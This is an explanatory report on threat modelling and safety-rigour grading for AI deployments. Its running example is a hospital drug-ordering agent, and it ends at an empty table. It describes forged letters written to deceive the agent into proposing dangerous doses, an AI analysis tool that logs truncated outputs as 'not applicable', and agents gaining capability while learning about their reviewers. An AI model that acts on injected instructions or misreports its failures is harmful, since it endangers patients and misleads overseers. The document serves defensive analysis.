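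These checks are useful for form, but they can miss gaps in the analysis. If the model writes "The ordering software SHALL reject any dose above 10 mg," the sentence could pass because it names who is responsible and can be tested, even if the analysis never mentions that a kidney result might arrive before the click. The tool can also record a failure as if it were a judgement. When DeepSeek V3 returned cut-off answers for eight slots, the tool marked those slots as not applicable. The log records the cut-off answers, but a reader who doesn't open it might assume someone had considered those cases.

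The tool is "self-validating" because its developers applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools as a class. From this they derived eight rules for running such a tool, such as logging every call to the model, to go with 21 rules for writing the analysis. Given the tool's description and all 29 rules, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced analyses that touched on all eight operating rules, according to a keyword search. Analyses by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini touched on three. An early run had suggested that coverage jumped when the models received the full set of rules. Tetteh and colleagues report that this result did not replicate under fixed settings, where the GPT pair's analyses touched on six of the eight when given no rules and three when given the full set.

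Their main test of behaviour used 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped categories. With the 21 writing rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference, so an organisation that uses a model this way should write specific rules. The scores measure whether a response avoids known kinds of bad analysis, so they don't show that the tool finds more hazards. No safety engineers independently scored the results.

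### Can people tell which threats are real?

People have to judge the content if software can check only the form. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment on this kind of judgement and first piloted it with 41 master's students. Each student saw 20 threats to two common software tasks, ten real and ten bogus, and had to select the realistic ones. In one bogus threat, an outsider without privileges submits code to a repository whose protection rules prevent it. Some students got a data flow diagram, some had to consult GPT-3.5 Turbo, some had the diagram and also had to consult the model, and some had only the written description.

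| Help available | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The students with only the model recognised more of the real threats than those with no help, but they also accepted more bogus ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. Those with both kinds of help did little better than chance, though with about ten students in each group, that result could be a fluke. It is more worrying that every student who consulted the model took its first answer. Most were new to security, and a 2024 poster, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats*, reports that ChatGPT rated bogus threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out.

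In the talk *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka (2025) reported the main results of the completed four-group experiment. Having some extra material was no better than having none, and having more of it did not help further. The talk gave no figures, so the groups may have performed equally well, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The finding on diagrams has more support. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 98 students in two countries and found that adding a data flow diagram to a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages, had no significant effect on how the students judged threats already on a list. A diagram may still help a team find threats.

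GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would probably reject more of the bogus threats. However, taking the first answer is a habit of the people using the model, and a better model gives them more reason to keep doing it.

### The competence shadow

A generated list may also affect which threats people think of themselves. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that a model's partial knowledge narrows the search of anyone who reads its analysis first. The "shadow" is whatever the analysis keeps the reader from considering. For example, a model may have detailed information about safety standards but little about how a particular ward works.

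Siddique describes four causes and gives each an illustrative value. The model's list shapes what reviewers consider relevant, so only 80% of the possible problems remain easy to think of. Reviewers spend most of their effort checking the list's entries, which leaves 30% for their own search. They doubt findings that aren't on the model's list and keep only 70% of them. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes cut the time for analysis to 60% of what it would have been.

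Suppose a person working alone finds 85% of the problems and the model finds 65%. If the person reviews the model's list, and keeps everything correct on it, together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 = 0.68,

or 68%, which is worse than the person alone. Siddique also derives how good the model would have to be for this arrangement to do no harm. The paper puts the threshold at 74%, but its own formula gives 84%, so the model would have to be almost as good as the person.

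The formulas follow from the definitions by elementary probability. The four effects multiply by definition, and Siddique says nobody has measured the values in safety work. The largest loss comes from the 30% figure, which assumes that someone with less than a third of the effort to spare finds less than a third as much. This may overstate the loss, since STRIDE teams that worked longer didn't find more. Siddique's most relevant evidence is a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the model's abilities. The experiment suggests such harm is possible but doesn't show that these four mechanisms cause it.

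Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. The published comparison gives 88% for three people working independently, but it counts only one person reviewing the model's list. The table below applies the formulas to one person in every case. The last column replaces the 85% with 36%, the STRIDE students' average.

| Division of work | Person alone finds 85% | Person alone finds 36% |
|---|---|---|
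| The person reviews the model's list | 68% | 66% |
| Both work separately, then someone merges the lists | 84% | 72% |
| The model only formats and cross-references | 84% | 35% |
| The person lists first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% | 56% |

In both columns, working separately does better than reviewing the model's list. Letting the person go first does much better than reviewing if the person is the stronger analyst, but worse if the model is. This is partly because Siddique assumes that people keep everything the model finds when its list comes first, but accept only 70% of its suggestions when it comes second. The 84% for separate work is a little too low, because merging a second list into a person's own can't remove anything from it. It also isn't comparable with the 90%, because the formula for separate work sets aside 12% of problems as blind spots that everyone shares, and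 the other formulas don't.

Time matters as much as order. Siddique says that time pressure also affects the person who lists first, but Siddique's 90% figure doesn't account for this. If managers cut that person's time to 60% too, the figure drops to 67%, and listing first is no better than reviewing the model's list.

### Who should list threats first?

People who know the system should probably write their own list before they see the model's. No experiment has compared the two orders in threat modelling, so this advice rests on Siddique's reasoning and on the students who took the first answer they got. But waiting loses little, because the model can produce its list just as easily an hour later. At the hospital, a nurse, a pharmacist and a security engineer could spend that hour on the shared surname, the late kidney result and the forged letter. Meanwhile, someone else could give the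 model the same description of the system without the team's list, so that neither list influences the other. They could then run the model again with the team's list and ask it to look for gaps.

The team still has to judge what the model adds, and the pilot suggests that asking the model whether its own entries are realistic is a bad way to do it. The team could compare each entry with the hospital's written assumptions and decide before asking for the model's opinion. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest that a good description should be specific to the system and include the design flaw, the reason it matters and a remedy. "An attacker may tamper with data" meets none of these criteria, while "A delayed approval message leaves the patient on the old dose" is at least specific to the system and includes a flaw someone can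 investigate.

The last column of the table suggests that inexperienced teams have the most to gain from a model's list, but the students in the pilot, who were mostly novices, were poor at rejecting false entries. An inexperienced team would do better to spend the hours it saves on a review by someone who can judge the list.

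## How much rigour does a given deployment need?

The AI laws and frameworks of 2026 mostly let developers decide how thorough an analysis should be. Older fields have rules for this, all of which make rigour depend on how bad a failure could be. The rules differ in which other factors count, and in whether a higher grade is supposed to prove that a system is safer or only requires more work.

### How older fields grade rigour

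IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It assigns each function one of four safety integrity levels. According to a poster from the instrument maker PR electronics, a level 1 function that people need only occasionally may fail at most one in every ten times they need it. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000. The dose limit in the hospital's ordering software is roughly this kind of function. In the earlier fault tree it let through one dangerous dose in five, so it would miss even level 1.

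For functions in constant use, the strictest target anyone may claim is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A hundred copies running day and night would need over 1,100 years to reach a billion hours, so nobody can test for it. Engineers can estimate such rates for parts that wear out, because they have failure records, but not for mistakes in design or software. The draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), concedes that the probability of these failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a manufacturer claim the target after meeting all the requirements for that level, and those requirements come from industry's experience and judgement.

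This is the weakest step in the scheme. A level 3 label on software means that people did level 3 work on it, not that it fails a tenth as often as level 2 software. McDermid and Pumfrey (2001), in *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?*, pointed out how little evidence there is for that kind of proportion. The levels still seem useful for planning work, because more review and testing presumably remove some faults, and buyers and suppliers need a common way to say how much of both they expect. But the hospital should not enter a failure probability of one in a hundred in its fault tree on the basis of a supplier's "level 2" label.

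The draft offers little for the language model itself. It sorts AI software into three classes and covers only two, one of them with extra requirements from a separate specification. The third class is for AI that engineers can't yet show to be safe by any known method, and a large language model probably belongs there. The separate specification is also unfinished, as its volume of worked examples, part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* series, was still a project after comments closed in April 2026. IEC (2026) still listed the third edition as in development when voting on it closed in November. For now, the hospital could ask for an integrity level for the dose limit but not for the model that proposes the doses.

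The US military gave up on failure probabilities as the sole basis for grading software. In the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), the reasoning is that most software serves one application, so there are no historical data from which to estimate how often it will fail. The grade depends instead on the severity of the worst mishap and on how much control the software has. Any possible death puts the severity in the top category, "catastrophic", and the control then determines the minimum work:

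| What the software does | Grade if a failure could kill | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts with no assured chance for anyone to detect a problem and step in | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in | 1 | The same |
| Issues commands that someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards against each hazard | 2 | The same, without the code |
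| Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| Has no bearing on safety | 5 | None |

The hospital agent waits for a clinician's click, which suggests the third row, but that row requires several independent safeguards. A clinician who approves by reflex is hardly one. If the approval logs show reflex approval, the agent moves up to grade 1 and somebody has to analyse the code. That analysis is useful for the software around the model but would achieve little for the model itself, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as code.

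A programme may leave the tasks for grade 1 incomplete, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as "high". Its manager has to choose between funding the tasks and preparing a formal assessment so that someone can accept a high risk. This is a better defence against compliance exercises than most, because missing analysis is recorded as a risk that someone must sign for.

The current edition is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which lightly amends the 2012 text. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in a Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, that a working group has found 62 gaps in the standard. At that point, nobody had decided whether to revise, replace or cancel it.

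Nuclear regulators use what they call a graded approach. The US Department of Energy's safety rule for its own nuclear sites, 10 CFR Part 830, ties the amount of analysis and documentation to factors such as the size of the hazard and the facility's stage of life. The rule forbids grading for the facility's formal safety limits and for the procedure for checking whether a change takes the facility outside its safety analysis. The second exception is worth copying in AI deployments. A light analysis is acceptable as long as people notice when it stops applying, so a hospital with a two-page threat model still needs a dependable way to learn that the vendor has replaced the AI model.

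### The railway's shortcut

European railways have the most practical scheme for an organisation with little time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), in its version of August 2015, whoever wants to change the railway first decides whether the change is significant. If it affects safety, they must consider six things:

- the credible worst case if it fails
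- how new it is, both to the industry and to the organisation making the change
- how complex it is
- whether anyone can monitor it and intervene
- whether anyone can go back to the old system
- what it adds up to together with other recent changes that seemed too small to count

The last of these suits AI especially well. A hospital might accept a reworded instruction to the agent in March, a new model in May and a faster way of reading records in July. Each change is too small to justify a new analysis, but together they mean that by August the hospital is running a system nobody has analysed.

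An insignificant change needs only a written justification. A significant one needs a full risk management process and an independent assessment, but the analysis can be short. A hazard needs no further analysis if a recognised code of practice already controls it, or if a similar system has proved acceptably safe in use. That system must have similar functions and interfaces, work under similar conditions, and still qualify for approval today. Only the remaining hazards need an explicit estimate of risk. Even if codes of practice cover every hazard, an independent assessor has to check that they apply.

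The hospital could use this to save a lot of effort. Multi-factor login and encrypted connections have good codes of practice, so the team can adopt those and spend its time on a problem that has no code, which is an approval that stays in force after the kidney result behind it is out of date. Relying on comparison with a similar system is riskier, because another hospital's good year with the same agent is weak evidence if that hospital uses a different model version or receives letters in another format. People made much the same mistake when they took the Nimrod's thirty years of flying as evidence that it was safe.

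The people who want the change also decide whether it is significant, and they avoid most of the work if they decide it is not. The regulation only partly addresses this conflict of interest. They must document their reasons, and the national safety authority supervises how they apply the rules. No such authority supervises a hospital's AI decisions, so it would be better for someone outside the project to decide whether a change is significant.

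### What a risk matrix can't rank

Many organisations decide how much attention a hazard gets with a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a grid can put risks in the wrong order. The grid in the Department of Defense's 2012 text makes it easy to construct a case. Suppose a programme defines a "remote" mishap as having a chance between one in a million and one in a thousand, and an "occasional" one as having a chance between one in a thousand and one in a hundred:

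| | Loss | Chance | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | $10 million | 2 in a million | $20 | Serious |
| Hazard B | $900,000 | 9 in a thousand | $8,100 | Medium |

The grid ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is about 400 times larger. Cox found that this problem is worst when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, as is usually the case, and that a matrix can then do worse than ranking at random. A matrix can also give very different harms the same rating. The military's severity scale counts any death as catastrophic, so it doesn't distinguish a wrong dose that kills one patient from a fault that gives the whole ward wrong doses.

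Some defend the distortion as deliberate, because people want to avoid severe harm more than its expected value suggests. The Department of the Air Force (2026) makes this argument in a supplement for its Arnold test complex, explaining that the matrix is not logarithmically scaled and that this reflects an aversion to hazards. Some aversion is reasonable, but ranking A first is justified only if a dollar of severe loss counts for more than 400 dollars of moderate loss. A manager who sees only the word "serious" does not know that they are endorsing that weight.

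The better reply is that the ratings at the Arnold complex mainly determine who has to accept a risk and how often it is reviewed. The commander accepts high risks, which staff review every year, while a squadron director can accept low ones, which are reviewed every three years. If a hazard is put in the wrong cell, the wrong person accepts it, which is bad but not as bad as spending the budget on hazard A. Cox himself asks for caution and for an explanation of the judgements built into a matrix, not for abolition. The hospital could sensibly use a matrix to decide which threats must go to the medical director, but it shouldn't use one to choose between fixing the forged letter and fixing the shared surname.

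### When does extra rigour pay for itself?

For losses that an organisation could absorb, a simple calculation does better than a grid. Extra rigour is worth its cost C if

p × L × Δr × a × e > C.

Here p is the chance that the deployment contains a threat that would cause a loss if nobody dealt with it, L is the size of that loss, and their product is the expected loss. The extra work reduces this only if it finds a threat that the ordinary work would have missed, so Δr is the *added* chance of finding it. Someone then acts on the finding with probability a, and the fix removes a share e of the risk. These last two terms summarise the later steps between finding a threat and having a lasting fix.

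With invented values of 0.05 for p, $20 million for L, 0.2 for Δr, 0.5 for a and 0.8 for e, the result is

0.05 × $20,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $80,000.

The hospital could spend up to $80,000 on the extra analysis. But suppose the contract is signed, the starting date is public and the vendor rarely changes anything on request, so that a falls to 0.05. The same analysis, with the same findings, is then worth $8,000. The manager should probably stop paying for analysis and negotiate with the vendor.

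The awkward term is Δr. No experiment has compared STRIDE with unaided work, so nobody has a good figure for it. The hospital can turn the test round and ask what it would have to believe. If the extra analysis costs $30,000, it pays for itself when

Δr > 30,000 ÷ (0.05 × 20,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.075.

A gain of eight percentage points would be enough, and a decent method could plausibly achieve that. With a at 0.05, the gain would have to be 75 points, and no method is likely to improve that much on an ordinary discussion among competent people. So the decision can be clear even when Δr is very uncertain.

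It helps to run the test separately for a more systematic search, more documentation and more independent review, because they affect different terms. A better search mainly raises Δr, while documentation mainly keeps e from falling later. An outside reviewer who reports directly to the medical director may raise both Δr and a, so the review could be the most worthwhile of the three even if the reviewer finds nothing the team had missed.

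C should include salaries, the effort of dismissing false threats, and the benefits lost while the deployment waits. If the agent would catch dangerous drug combinations that tired clinicians miss, a three-month analysis leaves patients without that help for three months. Advocates of rigour tend to leave out the effect of delay, which could be the largest part of C for some deployments.

### When the loss can't be averaged

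The test requires an estimate of p, which nobody can make for rare disasters. With a loss of $10 billion and the same Δr, a and e as before, the analysis is worth $80,000 if the chance of the threat is one in 10,000, and $800 if it is one in a million. Telling those two chances apart would take far better estimates than the seven teams at the ammonia plant managed, even though they were analysing a familiar kind of plant. If the threat is a capable attacker, p may have no stable value.

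Even a correct p would not rescue the test, because an expected value is an average over many repetitions, and somebody who is ruined by the first loss doesn't get the others. An organisation that runs a 1% risk of ruin every year has a

1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39,

or 39%, chance of being ruined within fifty years, however good the average year looks. Irreversible losses also take away the chance to correct a bad estimate. And the person who does the sum is often not the one who bears the loss. If the hospital sets L at what it would pay in compensation, it may find that a patient's life does not justify another week of analysis, a bargain the patient never agreed to.

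For such losses, the hospital should decide what must not happen before it considers cost. It can start with the constraint that no patient may have an active order for a dose they cannot tolerate. The team then assumes the threat exists, setting p to 1, and asks whether the design would still prevent the harm. The Department of Defense ranks the possible safeguards by effectiveness. The best is to remove the hazard, for example by keeping the agent away from blood thinners. Changing the design comes next, then adding a device that blocks the harm, then a warning. Procedures and training come last, and a programme should avoid relying on them alone for hazards that could kill. If several designs meet the constraint, the hospital can use cost to choose between them. British safety regulators go further and expect improvements to continue until the next one would cost grossly more than it is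 worth.

A critic could say that this has no natural stopping point, and that a hospital that insists on certainty will never deploy anything, including agents that would have saved lives. The railway regulation suggests an alternative, because it lets people show that a new system is at least as safe as an accepted one. The hospital could require that no more patients receive an intolerable dose with the agent than under the ward's current practice. It can measure this for ordinary errors from the ward's own records, but not for forged letters, because nobody sent those to the ward before there was an agent to read them. For forged letters, the hospital still needs a design that stays safe when one arrives.

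### When can experts do without a procedure?

How much a procedure adds depends on how good the experts' judgement is without it. Daniel Kahneman documented the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people who decide well quickly, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed that intuition deserves trust if the situation offers regular cues to what will happen next and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks don't have regular cues. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is reliable, because people can become very confident without either condition.

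Kahneman and Klein add that a professional may have real intuition for some parts of a job and none for others. An experienced pharmacist has judged thousands of doses and often learned within days which ones went wrong, so the hospital can trust their quick judgement that a dose looks too high. The same pharmacist has much less chance to learn when the agent is wrong. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous and a clinician reads thirty a day, they see a dangerous one about once a month. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, they see about three examples before the errors change.

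People who write threat models seldom find out which threats they missed, and some threats, such as a forged letter written to deceive a language model, may be outside everyone's experience. A fixed set of questions is most useful here because it makes people look in places their experience would not suggest. Weak intuition doesn't show that a structured method is good, though, since the method has had no better feedback than the people using it.

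### Criteria for a deployment

Seven properties of a deployment seem to matter most. Severity, reversibility and autonomy determine whether a deployment is high-consequence and how much harm a missed threat does. Novelty, the speed of feedback and the pace of change determine how likely experts are to miss a threat, for the reasons Kahneman and Klein give. The seventh is a capable adversary, who increases both the harm and the likelihood of a miss by looking for the cases that experts overlooked.

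This list omits likelihood for the same reason that the Department of Defense looked for another basis for grading software. It also omits the railway's criterion of complexity, because every deployment of a large language model is complex and the criterion would hardly distinguish between them. Complexity could reasonably be added back for agents that call on many other systems.

It makes more sense for the hospital to let severity and reversibility set a minimum grade, which the other five factors can raise, than to combine all seven factors into a score. If each factor earned up to five points and the total set the grade, low scores for a familiar, slow-changing system could offset a high score for the possibility of killing someone, and the total would have the same faults as the risk matrix.

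Now suppose the hospital is choosing between three versions of its agent. In the first, the agent only writes advice, and a clinician who agrees types the order. In the second, which is the version used so far, the agent acts after a click. In the third, it acts alone. A wrong dose could kill in all three, and the model is equally new and changes equally often. The other properties differ:

| | Advice only | Action after a click | Action alone |
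|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nothing happens until someone types an order | Until a nurse gives the drug | The same, but perhaps nobody is looking |
| Autonomy | Low | Low on paper; the approval logs decide | High |
| What a forged letter can do | Persuade a clinician | Get a plausible dose in front of a busy clinician | Change the order |
| Feedback on a wrong dose | Often immediate, as the clinician works out the order | Only if the clinician checks | When a patient gets worse |
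| Military grade | 3 | 2 at best, otherwise 1 | 1 |

An afternoon may be enough for the search in the advice-only version. A nurse, a pharmacist and a security engineer could list what might go wrong, apply STRIDE to the path that letters take, and write two pages that include their assumptions. The military grade would still require in-depth safety testing, which seems right because bad advice can kill if a clinician believes it. An outside reviewer would probably add little. But if clinicians start copying the advice without working out the dose themselves, the hospital is in effect running the second version and should analyse it that way.

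A system that acts once a clinician clicks to approve needs much more rigour, because its safety depends heavily on how reliably clinicians catch dangerous proposals. The Department of the Air Force puts human error in safety-critical work at between one in a thousand and one in ten, and therefore limits how much risk reduction a design can claim from a human check. If the hospital handles 300 letters a day, each leads to a proposal and one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, clinicians would let through about one dangerous proposal every nine years at the lowest error rate and eleven a year at the highest. The hospital can't choose its safeguards sensibly without knowing roughly where its clinicians fall in that range, so it should measure their error rate before writing any long document.

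This version also justifies the full combination of STPA, STRIDE and an attack catalogue. A second team should do its own analysis from scratch, and an independent reviewer should see the approval logs as well as the threat model. The dose limit and the check for changed laboratory results belong in software that the model can't influence. When the vendor changes the model, the team has to review its written assumptions, even if the vendor says the change is small.

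The third version removes the click and, with it, the only person who might notice a problem. Analysis can't make up for that, because all the remaining safeguards would have to work against errors and letters that nobody has seen yet. The hospital could still let the agent act alone on a short list of orders where the worst plausible mistake is minor and someone can correct it the next day, such as renewing an unchanged prescription for a mild skin cream. Ordinary software would have to enforce that list, and most of the rigour should go into choosing and enforcing it. For orders on the list, the agent is no longer a high-consequence deployment, and an afternoon's analysis may be enough again.

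## How can an organisation tell whether its threat modelling still affects decisions?

An organisation has to check what people did after the threat modelling, or set up a test in which a perfunctory analysis would produce a visibly different result from a good one. Reading the threat model isn't enough, because the two can look the same on paper. Before running either check, somebody should write down which result would count as bad. Otherwise people can explain away almost any result, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did with their pressure readings.

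### Did anything change?

The most direct test is to count how many analyses changed a design, a date or a permission. Someone outside the team can review the last 20 finished analyses and look for later changes that trace back to a particular finding. At the hospital, for example, the agent might have lost its access to blood thinners or had its starting date moved.

One analysis that changed nothing proves little, since the system may have been fine. A long run of them is harder to excuse. If a healthy process changes something in one analysis out of five, the chance that 20 in a row change nothing is

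0.8^20 = 0.01,

or 1%. For five in a row the chance is 33%, so a hospital with only a few AI tools would have to pool its results with other hospitals. The one in five is an assumption, as there seems to be no published figure for what is normal.

Teams can inflate the count by holding back a fix they had already planned and presenting it as a result of the analysis. To prevent this, they can file the planned design, date and permissions before the analysis starts. The person counting should also ignore changes that nobody had reason to resist, such as a relabelled button.

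If a reviewer has the power to stop a release, the hospital can check how they have used it. A reviewer who has never stopped anything may be ineffective, or teams may fix problems early because they know the reviewer would object. If teams do this, the reviewer's comments should show up in later designs. It is a worse sign if the reviewer first sees a system after its release date is public, reports to the person who wants the release, or can be overruled without a written reason. Formal authority achieves little if the reviewer doesn't read the material under review, as with the Nimrod's independent adviser. Managers can avoid review by calling a release a "minor update", so somebody should sample the changes that never reached the reviewer.

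### Do assumptions expire?

Each important assumption in a threat model needs an owner and a trigger, an event that obliges the owner to check it again. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version for an invented robotics company whose AI agent writes product code. The company's safety argument covers three months. If anyone changes the model version, the software around it or its permissions, the agent can't add code to the product until someone has revalidated the new set-up. This would probably work better than a calendar reminder because the people who want the agent back have a reason to get the check done, although they also have a reason to rush it.

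At the vendor's next upgrade, the hospital can test its triggers by comparing the date the new model began handling letters with the date the owners finished rechecking their assumptions. If the model came first, the triggers don't work. Someone can also ask owners, without warning, which assumptions they own and what would make each one false.

An owner can defeat the system by renewing every assumption in one afternoon, or by choosing a trigger such as "major model change" when the vendor calls every change minor. Software that suspends the agent when the version number changes is harder to evade. But an agent can change without a new version number. One participant in the robotics exercise worried that the agent might become more capable as it built up context and learned about the code and its reviewers. Assumptions about what an agent can do therefore need an expiry date as well as a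 trigger.

### Planted threats and past incidents

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting a threat in a diagram. At the hospital, a security engineer could add a flow that lets the agent bypass the dose limit by writing directly to the patient's record, then send the diagram for routine review. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting two or three substantial errors into a plausible analysis without telling the reader how many there are. To pass, the reader must find and explain every error, but isn't penalised for well-argued false alarms.

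A missed error is more informative than a pass, because a reviewer who notices only 70% of such errors would still catch all three about a third of the time. The hospital should also let any finding go through the normal channels and check whether it reaches the medical director, because a reviewer may report the problem to someone who drops it. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone builds from the diagram. Reviewers may learn the tester's habits, so the errors should come from real incidents elsewhere, and different people should write them.

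Real incidents at the hospital provide another test. After each incident or near miss, someone checks whether the threat model current at the time included the cause. If it didn't, the search was too narrow. If it did and nobody acted on it, the analysis has stopped affecting decisions, as with the Nimrod's hazard H73.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) made a similar comparison at an English hospital trust. Two teams had used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, and 13 of them (59%) were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. A team that studies the hospital agent could easily make the same mistake by listing many ways to give a wrong dose and forgetting that an approved dose might not be given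 at all.

The 59% is a rough figure because it is based on only 22 incidents, and staff don't report every incident. The incidents also happened before the analysis, so the comparison shows what the teams overlooked but not how well they predicted later problems.

A team can improve its score by writing vague entries, since "wrong dose" matches nearly any medication incident. Whoever judges the match should ask whether the entry would have led a reader to the incident's specific cause. The score also improves if staff stop reporting incidents, so the organisation should look into a sudden fall in reports.

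### How many threats did two teams both miss?

If two teams analyse the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose team A finds 20 real threats in the hospital agent, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. Team B found 10 of team A's 20, which suggests that team B finds about half of all threats. If its 15 are half, the total is 30:

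20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

About 5 threats are therefore missing. If only 3 had been on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and the hospital shouldn't rely on either list.

Biologists count fish in the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of the next catch carries a mark. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the method to literature searches and derive a better formula for small numbers. For the hospital, it gives

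(20 − 10 + 1) × (15 − 10 + 1) ÷ 10 = 6.6

missing threats, with a standard deviation of about 5. The hospital should therefore say that the teams probably missed somewhere between 2 and 12 threats, and even that range depends on two assumptions. Every threat must be equally easy to find, and one team's findings must not affect the other's.

Two teams that use the same checklist violate the first assumption. Suppose the agent faces 50 threats, but the checklist covers only 30 of them and neither team thinks of the other 20. Team A finds 20 of the 30, and team B finds 15. Since team B finds half of the threats on the checklist, it should find about half of team A's 20, so about 10 threats will be on both lists. These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives a total of 30, which is only the number of threats the checklist covers. The hospital thinks it has missed 5 threats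 when it has missed 25, and the out-of-date kidney result may be one of them.

Shared training has the same effect in a milder form. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the estimate for software bugs that account for some bugs being harder to find and some testers being better than others. These versions help with threats that are difficult to find, but no formula can count threats that nobody had any chance of finding. When the teams think alike, the simple estimate is best treated as a minimum.

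Giving the teams different methods reduces this problem but can create the opposite one. In one organisation in the automotive comparison by Tuma and colleagues, the STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, with 6 in common. That gives an estimated total of 26, against 19 actually found. But teams using eSTRIDE are meant to skip less important parts of the system, which accounts for some of the lack of overlap, so 26 may be too high. For high-priority threats alone, the STRIDE team's 4 were all among the eSTRIDE team's 8, so the simple formula gives a total of 8, which would mean that none were missed. Webster and Kemp warn against trusting the formula in this case, because both teams can still have missed something.

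The estimate is easy to manipulate. If team A tells team B about five threats before the lists are due, team B has 20 and the overlap rises to 15. The estimated total falls to 20 × 20 ÷ 15 = 26.7, and the apparent gap shrinks from 5 to less than 2, although nobody has found anything new. Both teams should therefore hand in their lists before they talk. Someone also has to remove false entries, which rarely appear on both lists and so make the gap look larger than it is.

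### Does the decision-maker understand the analysis?

Even a good threat model may have no influence if the person who approves the deployment doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues argue in an August 2026 proposal that this is becoming more likely, because developers are under time pressure and AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through. They would therefore assess the decision-maker as well as the documents.

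The decision-maker would have to show that they understand well enough the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision and what follows if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They would have to show that they can reason through each of these, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. They may rely on experts for some parts if they say which ones and why the trust is justified.

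They would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The hospital's medical director doesn't need to know how the language model works internally. But a director who doesn't know how often clinicians catch a wrong dose would have to find out, justify relying on someone who knows, or withhold approval.

Some of the proposed tests would be hard to pass by bluffing. In one, an expert prepares six changes to the system, such as halving the number of human overseers, and the decision-maker writes down what each would do before hearing the answer. The decision-maker passes if at least five predictions are correct or well reasoned. In another, the decision-maker explains the risks on one page to a production-line worker, who then answers questions about them. Other tests are much weaker because the decision-maker marks their own answers.

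Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on two scenarios. In one, a robotics company was at first deciding whether to deploy a coding agent for general use. The team found it couldn't rely on Google DeepMind's published safety case for the model, partly because that case assumed Google's own oversight. It narrowed the agent's use to product development, added controls, and finally changed the decision to whether the company should keep investing in controls and evidence. The other is a sketch based on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI. It explores how the approach would change when the stakes are extreme and direct evidence is scarce.

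The team regards the change of decision as a sign that the method works. However, the company was invented and had no waiting customers or launch date, so nothing was lost by changing the decision. The team also designed the tests of understanding but did not run them, and nobody knows whether people who pass would make better decisions. The exercise did reveal some gaps. One participant, playing the decision-maker, admitted to not understanding at all where the safety argument's target probability of 1 in 10,000 came from, and the argument included no derivation of it.

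### Which tests have evidence behind them?

In *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis*, Suokas and Rouhiainen (1988) observed that critics called safety analyses incomplete and inaccurate, although there had been little scientific evaluation of the methods. They proposed measuring reliability, validity and coverage. For a threat model, reliability could mean whether a second team gets the same result, validity could mean whether the listed threats match what really goes wrong, and coverage could mean much the same as recall. An organisation needs more than one of these measures, because two teams with the same blind spot would score well on reliability but badly on coverage.

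*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) measured one part of coverage by comparing the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOP worksheets from similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with those in the plants' engineering diagrams. Completeness varied with the facilitator's experience and the consistency of the method, and it tended to improve when teams repeated a study. The hospital could make a similar check in an afternoon by comparing its threat model with the ordering software's actual settings. It should look especially for safeguards that are in the threat model but not in the software.

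| Test | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
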